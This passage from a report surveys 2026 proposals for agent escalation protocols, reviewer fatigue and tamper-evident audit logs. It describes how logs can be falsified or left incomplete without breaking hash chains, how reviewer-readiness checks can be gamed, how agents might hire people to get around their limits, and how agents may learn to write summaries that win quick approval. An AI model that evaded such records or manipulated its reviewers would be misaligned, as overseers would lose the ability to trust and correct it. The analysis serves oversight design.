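MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, specifies the least about escalation. Zhu and Cai describe its elicitation feature, which lets a tool's server ask the user for structured input. The user's own application decides how to display the question, and the user can accept, reject or cancel. The airline's server could ask whether the traveller accepts the baggage fee, but it wouldn't have access to the 900-euro limit, and the airline would want the traveller to accept. Elicitation can therefore deliver an escalation, but something on the traveller's side has to decide when one is needed.

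*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a separate protocol for confirming an agent's decisions. According to Sato, CHEQ relies on the agent to ask, lets the person confirm or deny, and doesn't define what happens to the session while the agent waits for an answer. CHEQ's latest version dates from October 2025 and expired in April 2026. Internet-Drafts expire automatically after six months, so this doesn't mean that anyone rejected it.

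HEM fixes far more than CHEQ, including the triggers, the states of a session, the permitted answers, the time limits and the log entries. It also fixes mechanisms, requiring software to write its rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, and to sign each request with the Ed25519 algorithm. A quantum computer could eventually break Ed25519, and the request has no field for naming another algorithm, a weakness HEM shares with WEP. Implementers would also need seven of Sato's other drafts, which HEM lists as normative references, so HEM would be harder to use on its own than X.509 was.

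The draft is also changing quickly. Sato dated the first version 10 May 2026, and version 05 followed 51 days later and added ten kinds of interaction. Frequent revision is good for a draft, but it is a reason not to build the details into products yet.

In *A2H*, Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) start from a different problem: agents have no standard way to find the right person. They give each person a "Human Card" that lists skills, availability and contact details, so an agent can search for people much as it searches for tools. The agent then sends one of four kinds of message: a request for permission, for a choice between options, or for missing information, or a notice that needs no answer. An adapter turns the message into Slack buttons or a formatted email and turns the reply back into data.

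The evidence for A2H is one simulated case. An agent fixing a memory leak found an engineer, asked him which of two files to edit, and later asked for permission to restart the service. The case shows how the messages fit together, but Liang and colleagues gave no error rates for A2H or for the ordinary chat agent they compared it with.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a shared workspace where people and agents hand work to one another and a log records each step. The protocol's core has only seven methods, for joining or leaving a workspace, describing it, handling tasks and reading the log. Eleven optional profiles cover everything else. The Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP) similarly fixed four message types and left the authentication method open.

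But approval is part of CHAP's review profile, not its core, so two products could both support the core and still be unable to exchange an approval. OSI's options caused the same problem. CHAP would be more useful for safety if every product that lets agents act had to support the review profile.

That profile handles edits well because it records the agent's original proposal, the reviewer's changes and the reason for them. It can also show whether the reviewer refined the agent's decision or replaced it. A reviewer's change may itself need to be escalated. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an agent proposes a customer credit above its limit, and a reviewer changes the amount. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to agree.

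| Design | Version | What it mainly fixes | Evidence of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP elicitation | July 2026 revision | A tool's question to the user | Part of a protocol already in use |
| CHEQ | October 2025, expired | Confirmation of one action | Not established |
| HEM | Version 05, June 2026 | Enforcement around the agent | No implementation section in the draft |
| A2H | 2026 paper | Finding and messaging a person | One simulated case |
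| CHAP | Version 0.2, June 2026 | A shared workspace and its log | Two implementations from its own authors |

Of the four newer designs, CHAP has the best evidence. Its two implementations, written in different programming languages, pass the same tests. This is weaker evidence than two independent companies making their products work together. Shahid and colleagues advise anyone who needs firm stability to wait for version 1.0.

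### Where the designs agree

The three fullest designs share most of the message, even though their authors started from different problems.

| Part | HEM | A2H | CHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed action | Requested action and current state | Summary and details | The draft under review |
| Reason | Trigger and details | Reason and context | References to policies |
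| Permitted answers | Six decisions | Options listed in the message | Approve, reject, edit, abstain or escalate |
| Expiry | Time limit for each person | None in the message format | Deadline |
| When to ask | Ten triggers | Three triggers | Workspace policy |
| Who answers | Ordered list | Search by skill and availability | Routing among members |

The first five rows look fairly stable. The formats differ, but an engineer could translate most of one format into another, and A2H could easily add an expiry time. The ideas are also older than AI agents. Okutomi takes its handling of delegated work from WS-HumanTask, an existing standard for giving tasks to people. Public code already implements part of Okutomi's design, including the records of who is responsible and what they replied, but control of the action itself is still in development.

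There is much less agreement on when an agent should ask. A2H has an agent ask when its confidence in the next step falls below a threshold (0.8 in the simulated case), when an action is irreversible, or when the agent gets stuck in a loop. The confidence trigger could easily miss the 930-euro payment, because the agent may be 99 per cent sure that the traveller wants the seat. The trigger for irreversible actions would catch it only if somebody had marked non-refundable payments as irreversible.

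A confidence threshold is also hard to share between products. CHAP can carry a model's confidence score, but Shahid and colleagues don't claim that scores from different models are comparable. If a standard required every agent to ask a person when its confidence fell below 0.8, a model that habitually overstated its confidence would ask less often than a more cautious one.

The draft *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) gives systems a common way to express how much assurance an action needs before it proceeds, and to record the decision. Each vendor still works out the risk itself.

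The designs also differ on who should answer. A2H makes people searchable by agents, while Okutomi excludes them from agent searches unless they opt in, and even then hides their contact details. The choice affects security as well as privacy. Zhu and Cai describe a study of 303 jobs on RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people. The study traced 99 to channels that software uses, and found jobs on the site that involved impersonation and getting around identity checks. An agent that can choose and pay a person to help it may be able to use that person to get around its own limits.

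### Approving without looking

Even if all these designs worked perfectly, people could still approve harmful actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also tend to accept a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. An agent's plans, tool calls and reasoning can arrive faster than anyone can read them, so reviewers take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan.

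Loss of skill takes longer. A person who hands a task to an agent gets less practice and becomes worse at spotting mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator of a reliable machine rarely has to step in and so is least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could make later agents worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, agents may learn to write confident summaries that people approve quickly.

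This position paper relies on earlier research on automation, studies of AI users and developers' accounts of their own work. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from approving a payment. The evidence makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how many harmful actions a reviewer would miss. Employers could measure that directly by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches, as the paper suggests.

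Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, they argue, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person has to keep track of. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but a tired reviewer may not read those either.

Sato tries to detect tired reviewers with a "Human Readiness Score" between 0 and 1. The score combines the speed of the reviewer's answers (weight 0.25), their variety (0.20), how often the reviewer gives a written reason when one is recommended (0.20), the length of the session (0.20) and signs of emotional strain (0.15). If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, the software blocks that person's approvals, for 30 minutes by default.

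Suppose a reviewer has just started work, approves ten requests in two seconds each, writes no reasons and shows no strain. The first three measures are 0 and the last two are 1, so the score is

0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.35,

and the software steps in. If the reviewer instead types "ok" as the reason each time, the third measure rises to 1 and the score to 0.55. The reviewer can then carry on without even a logged warning, because the software checks only that a reason is there.

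Two of HEM's rules also seem to conflict. In one of Sato's examples, a purchasing agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the reviewer's time on each falls from 45 seconds to under three, so the software makes the reviewer rest. But another rule, meant to stop attackers from tiring reviewers, replaces the rest with an alert if more than 40 per cent of the requests in the last 15 minutes came from one agent session. If the purchasing agent sent all its requests in one session, the reviewer would get no rest.

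The draft cites no study for its weights or thresholds. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend watching for falling review times, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

### Asking less often

A simpler remedy is to ask people only about actions that could have serious consequences or are hard to undo, and to let software check the rest. For this reason, Liang and colleagues want agents to contact people as little as possible. Mitchell and colleagues would also group related actions so that a person can judge them together.

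In an invented example, an agent takes 200 actions a day, of which four are harmful. A person asked to approve all 200 catches 30 per cent of the harmful ones, or 1.2 a day on average. A person asked to approve only the 20 riskiest catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions among them. If those 20 include three harmful actions, the average doubles to 2.4 a day. If they include only one, it falls to 0.8, which is worse than asking about everything.

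The result depends on how well cost and reversibility identify harmful actions. They work well for a non-refundable fare but less well for an email that reveals a secret, because sending it costs nothing and may look routine. Zhu and Cai also point out that several permitted actions can add up to one that nobody would have permitted. For example, an agent with a limit of 900 euros per purchase could spend 1,740 euros in two payments of 870.

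Asking people to review decisions less often also doesn't stop them from losing skill, and may make the loss worse because they get less practice. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want reviewers to do the underlying work without AI from time to time, take breaks and rotate between tasks. They also want reviews done by people who don't benefit from an approval. Employers can arrange these measures, but a message format can't, and people using an agent outside work, such as to book a holiday, have no employer to arrange them.

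### Which fields to fix now

Standards writers could reasonably fix these parts of the message now:

- an identifier that stays the same from the question to the final action;
- the exact action, including the amount, the recipient and whether anyone can undo it;
- the reason for asking, from a list that can grow;
- the permitted answers, including a plain refusal;
- the deadline, and what happens if nobody answers;
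- the person responsible for the answer, separately from the software that sent it.

All of these would still be useful if vendors changed their models or how they judge risk, so replacing them should stay easy. Approval should cover only the action shown. For example, if the fare rises from 930 to 945 euros after the traveller agrees, the agent has to ask again. The audit record should provide the evidence to prove later that the approval was genuine.

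New answers will appear, and old software should treat any it doesn't recognise as "not approved", so that a mistake delays a payment instead of releasing it. An unfamiliar reason is less dangerous, and the software can show it to the person. Testers could occasionally send meaningless reason codes, as browsers do with GREASE, to find products that reject them.

For now, the standard should not require confidence thresholds, risk formulas, readiness scores, rest periods or particular methods of finding people. Vendors could still send a risk score in an optional field that identifies the scoring method, as a TLS connection identifies its cipher. Meanwhile, a regulator or an employer could require human review of certain irreversible payments without choosing a risk formula.

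Standardizing these fields may prevent little harm by itself, because people can still approve a request without reading the question. It would make careless approval easier to study, since researchers could compare response times and refusal rates across many products. They would still need planted errors or later evidence of harm to identify bad approvals, because the log doesn't show whether a payment approved in two seconds should have been approved.

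## Audit records for agents

A month after a traveller approves a payment, the bank may need proof that the traveller approved that particular payment. The evidence is usually a log, usually written by the software that ran the agent. In 2026, several groups proposed standard formats for such logs, mostly with some protection against later tampering. That protection is useful, but it can't reveal an action that the software never logged.

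### What a log entry holds

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, an Internet-Draft, requires eleven fields in every entry. If the travel agent pays the airline, its entry might look like this:

| Fields | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry identifier, time | Entry 43, 14:32:08 |
| Agent identifier, software version | travel-agent.example, 2.1.0 |
| Session | The Lisbon booking |
| Type of action, details | Tool call; the payment service and a hash of the parameters |
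| Outcome | Success |
| Trust level | L2, meaning that an authority has vouched for the agent's identity |
| Identifier of the previous entry, hash of the previous entry | Entry 42 and its hash |

To protect privacy, Sharif has agents log a hash of a payment's parameters instead of the amount and the payee. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data. Someone who still has the original payment request can check that it matches the log entry, but an auditor with only the log can't find out how much the agent paid or to whom.

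The hash also doesn't fully hide the request. If the amount is at most 1,000 euros, an employee who knows everything else in the request can work it out. There are only 100,000 possible amounts, counting in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second to find the match. Adding a random number to each request would prevent this.

### What a hash chain proves

Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so the entries form a chain. Suppose entry 42 records that the traveller refused the payment, and someone later changes the refusal to an approval. The hash of entry 42 then no longer matches the hash stored in entry 43, and a program that checks the chain reports the mismatch.

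A more careful forger would also recompute the hashes in entry 43 and every entry after it. Anyone who can write to the file can do this, because it needs no secret. Digital signatures make forgery harder because the forger also needs the agent's private key, but the company that operates the agent has that key. To detect forgery by the operator, somebody else must hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent hash. If the operator then rewrites earlier entries, the recomputed hash will not match the checkpoint.

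None of these measures can reveal that the software never wrote an entry. If the agent makes a second payment and does not log it, the next entry follows entry 43 and the chain is still valid.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would reveal that a coding agent's log was false. They made the agent's software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

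Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model returned three at once, the program rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program. Every entry in those logs was true, and a reader could not tell that anything was missing.

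Reading audit records carefully is a poor substitute for keeping better ones. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and had human readers vote in groups of three on whether a log had been altered. The groups noticed 37 per cent of the changes and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the unaltered logs. One AI model detected 85 per cent of the changes but also flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered logs. The other two models each detected 49 per cent of the changes.

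### A second record

Dai and colleagues propose keeping a second record outside the agent's software. A relay between the software and the model copies every request and reply, and the computer the agent works on records every program it starts and every file it changes. An auditor then compares this outside record with the agent's own log. Items that appear only in the outside record were omitted from the agent's log, and items that appear only in the agent's log were invented or altered.

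In one test, researchers set the rules for this comparison before making any of the logs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. However, the agents were fixing software in a closed environment, and each task lasted at most seven minutes. An outside record of the travel agent would show that it sent a payment request, but only the payment service's records would show whether any money moved.

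The method also assumes that the operator, who runs the outside record, is honest. To check that record, the researchers asked the model's provider for its own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched. Payment services and airlines keep records too, so there is often evidence the operator doesn't control, but no widely used software collects it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

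### What the proposals fix

Sharif's draft fixes more details of a single entry than the other drafts do, including the algorithms. It allows only SHA-256 for hashes and one elliptic-curve method for signatures. Like the escalation draft HEM, it has no field that identifies the algorithm, and none of the mandatory or optional fields in its March version identifies the format version.

The draft is more flexible about content. New types of action can be added to a public list, and programs should preserve any unfamiliar fields in an entry. In most protocols, ignoring unfamiliar fields is enough, but in a hash chain, dropping one when copying an entry changes the hash and breaks the chain.

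*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a data format for recording a whole session with an agent. The format covers the user's messages, the model's replies and reasoning, tool calls, their results, and system events. The entry for a tool call includes the actual parameters, not just a hash of them. Each record includes its format version, and every part of it accepts extra fields, so companies can convert their existing logs without losing information. For signatures, the draft uses COSE, an existing IETF standard in which a signature can identify its algorithm.

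Even good records from one company may not settle a dispute between several companies. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To get a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents ignored the instruction.

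Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's system, the agents and the outside services each keep records. Every request would carry an identifier shared across the whole task, a reference to the event that prompted it, and the names of the party acting and the party it acts for. An auditor could then match the records and find where "cheap" was dropped. The draft specifies who records what and how the identifiers pass between systems, but its field names are placeholders. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

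Receipts help detect an operator who alters its records later. The operator sends a signed record, or just its hash, to an independent service that keeps an append-only public list. The service returns a receipt proving that the record existed in that form when it arrived. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) adds a link to the action itself. One record contains a hash of the request that the system authorised, and a second contains a hash of the request it sent. If the system authorised a payment of 930 euros but sent one for 1,930, the hashes differ. A receipt can't prove that the list is complete, because an operator can hide a payment by not registering it.

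OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor their software. Its conventions for AI give standard names to events such as a model call or an agent's use of a tool. A monitoring program can then read data from many products, but the standard names are no evidence that the data are true.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these IETF drafts to become the official work of an IETF working group, which adopted it in September 2026. It explains how agents can use existing standards to prove their identity and obtain permissions, and it lists the minimum contents of an audit record. The draft is now called AIMS, for AI Identity Management System.

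| Proposal | What it mainly fixes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | Fields, hashes and signatures of each entry | Individual draft, second version August 2026 |
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Data format for a session | Individual draft, second version August 2026 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Roles and shared identifiers | Individual draft, second version September 2026 |
| Munoz | Signed authorisations with receipts | Individual draft, July 2026; partial implementation |
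| AIMS | Minimum contents of an audit record | Working-group draft, September 2026 |
| OpenTelemetry | Names for events and measurements | In development, with early versions in use |

"Individual" means that the authors submitted the draft themselves, which anyone may do. Other drafts include *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), which builds on Sato's escalation draft. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a meeting to form a working group on common audit records (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July, as the request's history page shows.

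There is little sign that anyone uses the new formats yet. The IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists other drafts that build on the conversation format, but these don't show that any product uses it. Munoz's own implementation doesn't fill in the field for the person the agent acts for.

### Checking a firm's claim

Even complete logs are of little use until somebody decides what to prove with them. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examines one claim, "a person approves every external email", made by a firm whose agent summarises and emails documents. The case is a teaching example, so the logs are invented and no agent ran.

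The claim is too vague to check because it doesn't specify a period, a policy or any records. Zhao rewrites it as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a grant for each email, which is a permission from an authorization server separate from the agent. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

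The evidence comes from three logs: the agent's own, the server's log of grants, and the log of the mail gateway through which all external email must pass. There are three possible verdicts:

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every email the claim covers, and each one complied.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records can't settle the matter, and the auditor names what is missing.

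Zhao then goes through five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | All three logs agree on one email, and a person approved its grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied; the rest of March is still open |
| C | An email to press@example.net has a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the complete server log has no grant for it | Claim contradicted |
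| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and shows three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

State C contradicts the rewritten claim, but the firm's original sentence could still be true, since somebody may have clicked "yes" in the chat window. Zhao accepts that the verdict doesn't show the user never meant to send the email. The stricter test is still reasonable, because the agent's software wrote the confirmation and could have invented it or shown the user a different recipient. Kasselman and colleagues also require a system to tie any such confirmation to a grant from the server.

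Reporting a violation in state D would be wrong, because the lost log may have contained a grant. Zhao would report the loss separately as a failure of record-keeping. This is fair to an honest firm, but it gives a dishonest one a reason to lose the log, since the worst verdict for that email then becomes "undecidable". A customer could remove this incentive with a contract that counts a missing log as a breach.

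In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email in a way that its software doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell.

#### Three conditions for a supported claim

Zhao proves that certain kinds of evidence can never support such a claim. Imagine two versions of March in which the agent's log shows the same two approved emails. In the second version, the agent also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. An auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the auditor has to answer "undecidable".

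Three conditions follow from this argument. The first is coverage, which means evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. This evidence usually comes from an independent record of every relevant action, such as the gateway's log.

The second condition is that the authorisation is bound to the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect. If the independent records show that a person approved "an email" but don't show the approved recipient, an auditor can't tell an approved email to the firm's lawyer from an unapproved email to a newspaper.

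The third is completeness as well as integrity. Signatures and hash chains protect the integrity of the entries the agent's software wrote, and they verify equally well in both versions of March.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee support, since every email must also comply with the policy. The proofs assume that independent records are accurate and that the team running the agent can't change them. In Zhao's case, the other two logs come from the same firm's identity and IT departments. Those logs may satisfy the firm's own auditor, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm would want evidence from outside it, such as records from the recipient's mail server.

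### The missing recipient

Zhao also compared the claim with the seven items that AIMS requires in an audit record. In the July version of the draft, these are:

- the agent's identifier;
- the person or system it acts for;
- the tool or resource it uses;
- the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it;
- the time and an identifier for matching records;
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision;
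- any later withdrawal of permission or other remedy, and its cause.

The list doesn't include the action's arguments, such as an email's recipient. An entry for the flight could therefore show that the travel agent, acting for the traveller, had permission to use the payment service and did so at 14:32. The entry would look the same whether the agent paid 930 euros to the airline or 9,300 euros to a thief.

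AIMS sets a minimum, so firms can record more. The identifier may also lead an auditor to a payment service's log that includes the amount, but the auditor then depends on that service to have kept the log and to share it. The sample action record from Kühlewind and Birkholz has the same gap, since it shows that an agent created a calendar event but not what the event was.

### Would a fixed list be premature?

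By the earlier test, whether a list like the one in AIMS is premature depends largely on how hard it would be to replace. Replacing it should be easy, because adding a field takes little work as long as older programs preserve fields they don't recognise.

Unlike a new plug or cipher, a better logging standard can't make up for earlier omissions. If a firm leaves email recipients out of its logs throughout 2027, an auditor can't tell from those logs where the emails went, even if a 2028 revision requires recipients. This strengthens the case for fixing a minimum list of log fields now and for including the arguments of each tool call in it.

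Extensible fields are only a partial solution. They let a firm add the recipient immediately, but another firm can leave it out and a third can give it a different name, and all three will comply with the standard. SBOM formats have the same problem. Firms also have little reason to record more than the minimum if the extra entries could be used against them.

Common field names would help, but they are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to OpenTelemetry's AI conventions in five successive versions. One change replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, so an auditor who searches for the old name will miss newer entries. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate home in June 2026 so they could change at their own pace, and that they had no official release there by 21 August.

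OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* limits the disruption by telling makers of existing tools to keep the old names unless a user asks for the new ones. This keeps a company's monitoring working, but an auditor comparing two companies may have to handle both sets of names.

A list of fields also needs somebody to maintain it. DICOM, the standard for medical images, based its audit messages on an IETF document, RFC 3881. The IETF no longer maintains that document, and DICOM's message format has gradually diverged from it. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) warns that other documents still refer to RFC 3881 as the underlying standard.

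A sensible minimum would add to the AIMS list the arguments that determine what a tool call does, or a hash of them and the location where the firm keeps the originals. The standard needn't name every argument in advance, because each tool's published description could identify the ones that matter, such as the recipient and attachment for an email or the payee and amount for a payment. Each entry should also state its format version. Setting these requirements in 2026 doesn't look premature, but requiring a single signature algorithm or trust scale would.

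### What fuller logs cost

Recording arguments makes logs more useful to auditors but more dangerous if they leak. Prompts, replies and the results of tool calls often contain personal data. Birkholz and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, because several existing security rules require it. Kühlewind and Birkholz would allow a firm to register only a hash with the receipt service and keep the content under its own control. The registration would still reveal that something happened at a particular time.

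Shared identifiers create a different privacy problem. The identifier that lets an auditor connect the flight, the hotel and the payment could also let the companies involved combine what they know about the traveller. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or giving each service a different identifier when the services don't need to match their records.

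People may also ask a firm to delete their data, which is hard to do in a chain built to expose deletions. Sharif's answer is a "tombstone", an entry that replaces the deleted content but preserves the chain. The conversation format is designed to allow something similar. Slides from an IETF meeting describe removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the session.

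Trade secrets are also at risk. A firm's prompts may contain its prices or its customers' documents, and the context passed from one agent to the next reveals roughly how large a task is and who worked on it before. An airline could learn from this context which subcontractors a booking agency uses. Firms will probably object more to a standard that sends such details to business partners than to one that makes them available only to an auditor.

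Storage looks like a smaller obstacle. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the outside record needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the agents' own logs. It actually took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the programs rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each copy. At those ratios, a firm with one terabyte of agent logs would need roughly one to three more terabytes, though agents that handle long videos or large databases could require very different amounts.

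The model's written reasoning is the most doubtful part of a full log. The first version of the conversation format presented this reasoning as a way for reviewers to understand an agent's decisions. In the August version, Birkholz and colleagues warn that the visible reasoning might differ from the reasoning that produced the action. They don't test how often this happens, but an auditor can't assume that it never does.

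Written reasoning can still help an engineer find out why an agent chose the wrong flight, and a contradiction between the reasoning and the action is worth investigating. But the reasoning is weak evidence that the agent followed a policy, because it is the model's own account of itself. None of the verdicts in Zhao's email case depends on it. A standard should provide a field for reasoning but let firms leave it blank, because reasoning can contain a lot of private and confidential material.

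## Standards bodies and governments decide what to fix in 2026

The drafts on escalation and audit records will take effect only if vendors adopt them or a government makes them compulsory. In 2026 the IETF considered a new working group on agent communication, the US government issued voluntary advice on incidents, and the European Union postponed logging and oversight duties that were already law. MCP's maintainers kept changing the protocol, which connects models to tools, without waiting for any of these bodies.

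Flanagan (2026) wrote in October, in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, that new AI standards efforts seemed to appear almost weekly, but that the W3C and the IETF duplicated each other's work less than one might expect.

### The vote in Vienna

The IETF began in March 2026 with a session to list existing work on communication between agents and identify what it could usefully take on, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. Four months later, its meeting in Vienna included three sessions on agents. Forkast reports that a proposal on how agents find one another was deferred and that a session on collaboration among many agents ended quietly. The third proposal, agentproto, went to a show of hands.

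The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) sets out three things its supporters wanted a working group to produce. The first was a study of use cases and of the gaps in existing protocols. The second was a protocol for sessions, which are continuing exchanges whose participants need to keep track of what has already happened. The third was a framework showing how sessions fit with identity, permissions and transport.

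The draft charter excluded how agents reason and plan, and the design of the screens people see. It allowed work on user confirmation at the protocol level, to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. The group could therefore have standardised the travel agent's question about the 930-euro bill, but not how the agent decides to ask it.

The supporters gave the example of a business trip. A traveller says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" when several agents at different firms are already working on the booking. HTTP, the web's protocol, treats each request separately, and WebSocket, which keeps a connection open, has no way to close only part of a conversation. A shared session would show every agent which tasks belong to the trip, so the hotel's agent could stop while the airline's carried on.

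The draft minutes from the IETF (2026), which one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent, give these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
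| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

If the same 210 people took part in both counts, at least 68 of them (154 + 124 − 210) wanted a group but rejected its scope. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, who supported the proposal, warned against reading "is it correct?" as "is it complete?", since some may have voted no because they wanted to add something. The show of hands wasn't binding, and the chairs took the question of scope to a mailing list.

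The last two rows are the most worrying because more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the result. OSI also had plenty of authors. But the count doesn't show who the 42 people who offered to implement it were, and a protocol can spread from a few implementations if they belong to companies with many users.

### Start, wait or do less

Supporters of an early start feared fragmentation. Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks that each carried messages in their own way, so developers had to connect them with custom code. Twelve frameworks make 66 pairs, and each pair may need its own converter. With a shared protocol, each framework needs only one connection. Cullen Jennings of Cisco thought the IETF's strictness about security and privacy was a reason to do the work there, although he doubted that some of the uses could be made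 reasonably secure today.

Grace Rachmany replied that what supporters called fragmentation might be early experimentation. Richard Barnes asked for an example of such a session layer working in a simpler setting, and suspected that the problem belonged in applications. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of MCP and A2A (the protocol that connects agents to one another) would rebuild them on top of something new when both already handled sessions and context at scale.

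Stephen Farrell's argument for waiting was about permissions. When a traveller's agent passes part of a booking to an agency, which passes part of that to an airline, each should have only the authority it needs for its own job. Farrell thought the information they would have to pass along was very complicated, and said no proof of concept showed that anyone could handle it safely. He suggested that the IETF let others produce one before deciding which gaps to fill.

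This is a sensible way to avoid another WEP, but a successful proof of concept may become the de facto standard before the IETF reviews it. That could still turn out well. TLS grew out of a protocol Netscape had already deployed, although its designers then spent years removing old weaknesses.

Brian Trammell wanted to start with much less, just the minimum set of building blocks needed to handle the new part of the problem. He argued that agents are just programs talking to each other, and that the new part is how often their connections change. It might therefore be worth standardising an identifier that travels with a task, plus rules for passing it on. A2A already has such an identifier, and Trammell suggested that the IETF define its meaning so that other protocols could use it too.

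Trammell's proposal looks the best of the three for safety. An identifier would be easier to replace than a full session protocol, and both escalation messages and audit records need one. But it wouldn't solve Farrell's problem. Ted Hardie wanted to keep a token showing that a message relates to a task separate from one authorising an action. The identifier for the Lisbon trip would show an airline's agent which trip a payment belongs to, but not whether the traveller had authorised it.

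Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out another gap. Under the charter, agents should be auditable, but sessions end and credentials expire. An auditor who examines a payment a year later needs to know who was responsible for the agent at the time. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership as a separate building block or assume another group was dealing with it.

The programme for the next meeting, IETF 127 in San Francisco in November, included a session on AUDIT, the proposal for tracing what agents do that the IETF had turned down in July. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes agent identity as a recurring theme of the meeting. The working groups for OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access, and for the identity of running programs held a joint session, where they discussed whether an identifier refers to a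 piece of software or to one running copy of it. The difference matters if an agent creates a second agent to do part of its job. Flanagan writes about digital identity, so her account doesn't show whether agentproto has an agreed charter.

Flanagan also illustrates the privacy risk of shared identifiers. A traveller who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing reveals far more than one who makes several visits to airline websites. But a service can often check that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave that permission.

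### MCP changed while people used it

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and corrected it after release. Other vendors adopted it before any formal standards body had approved it, which made it a de facto standard.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release, with no standard method of authorization |
| March 2025 | Authorization based on OAuth; optional session identifiers; several messages in one batch |
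| June 2025 | Access tokens tied to a particular server; questions to the user; batches removed |
| December 2025 | Anthropic hands MCP to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation |
| July 2026 | Sessions removed from the protocol |

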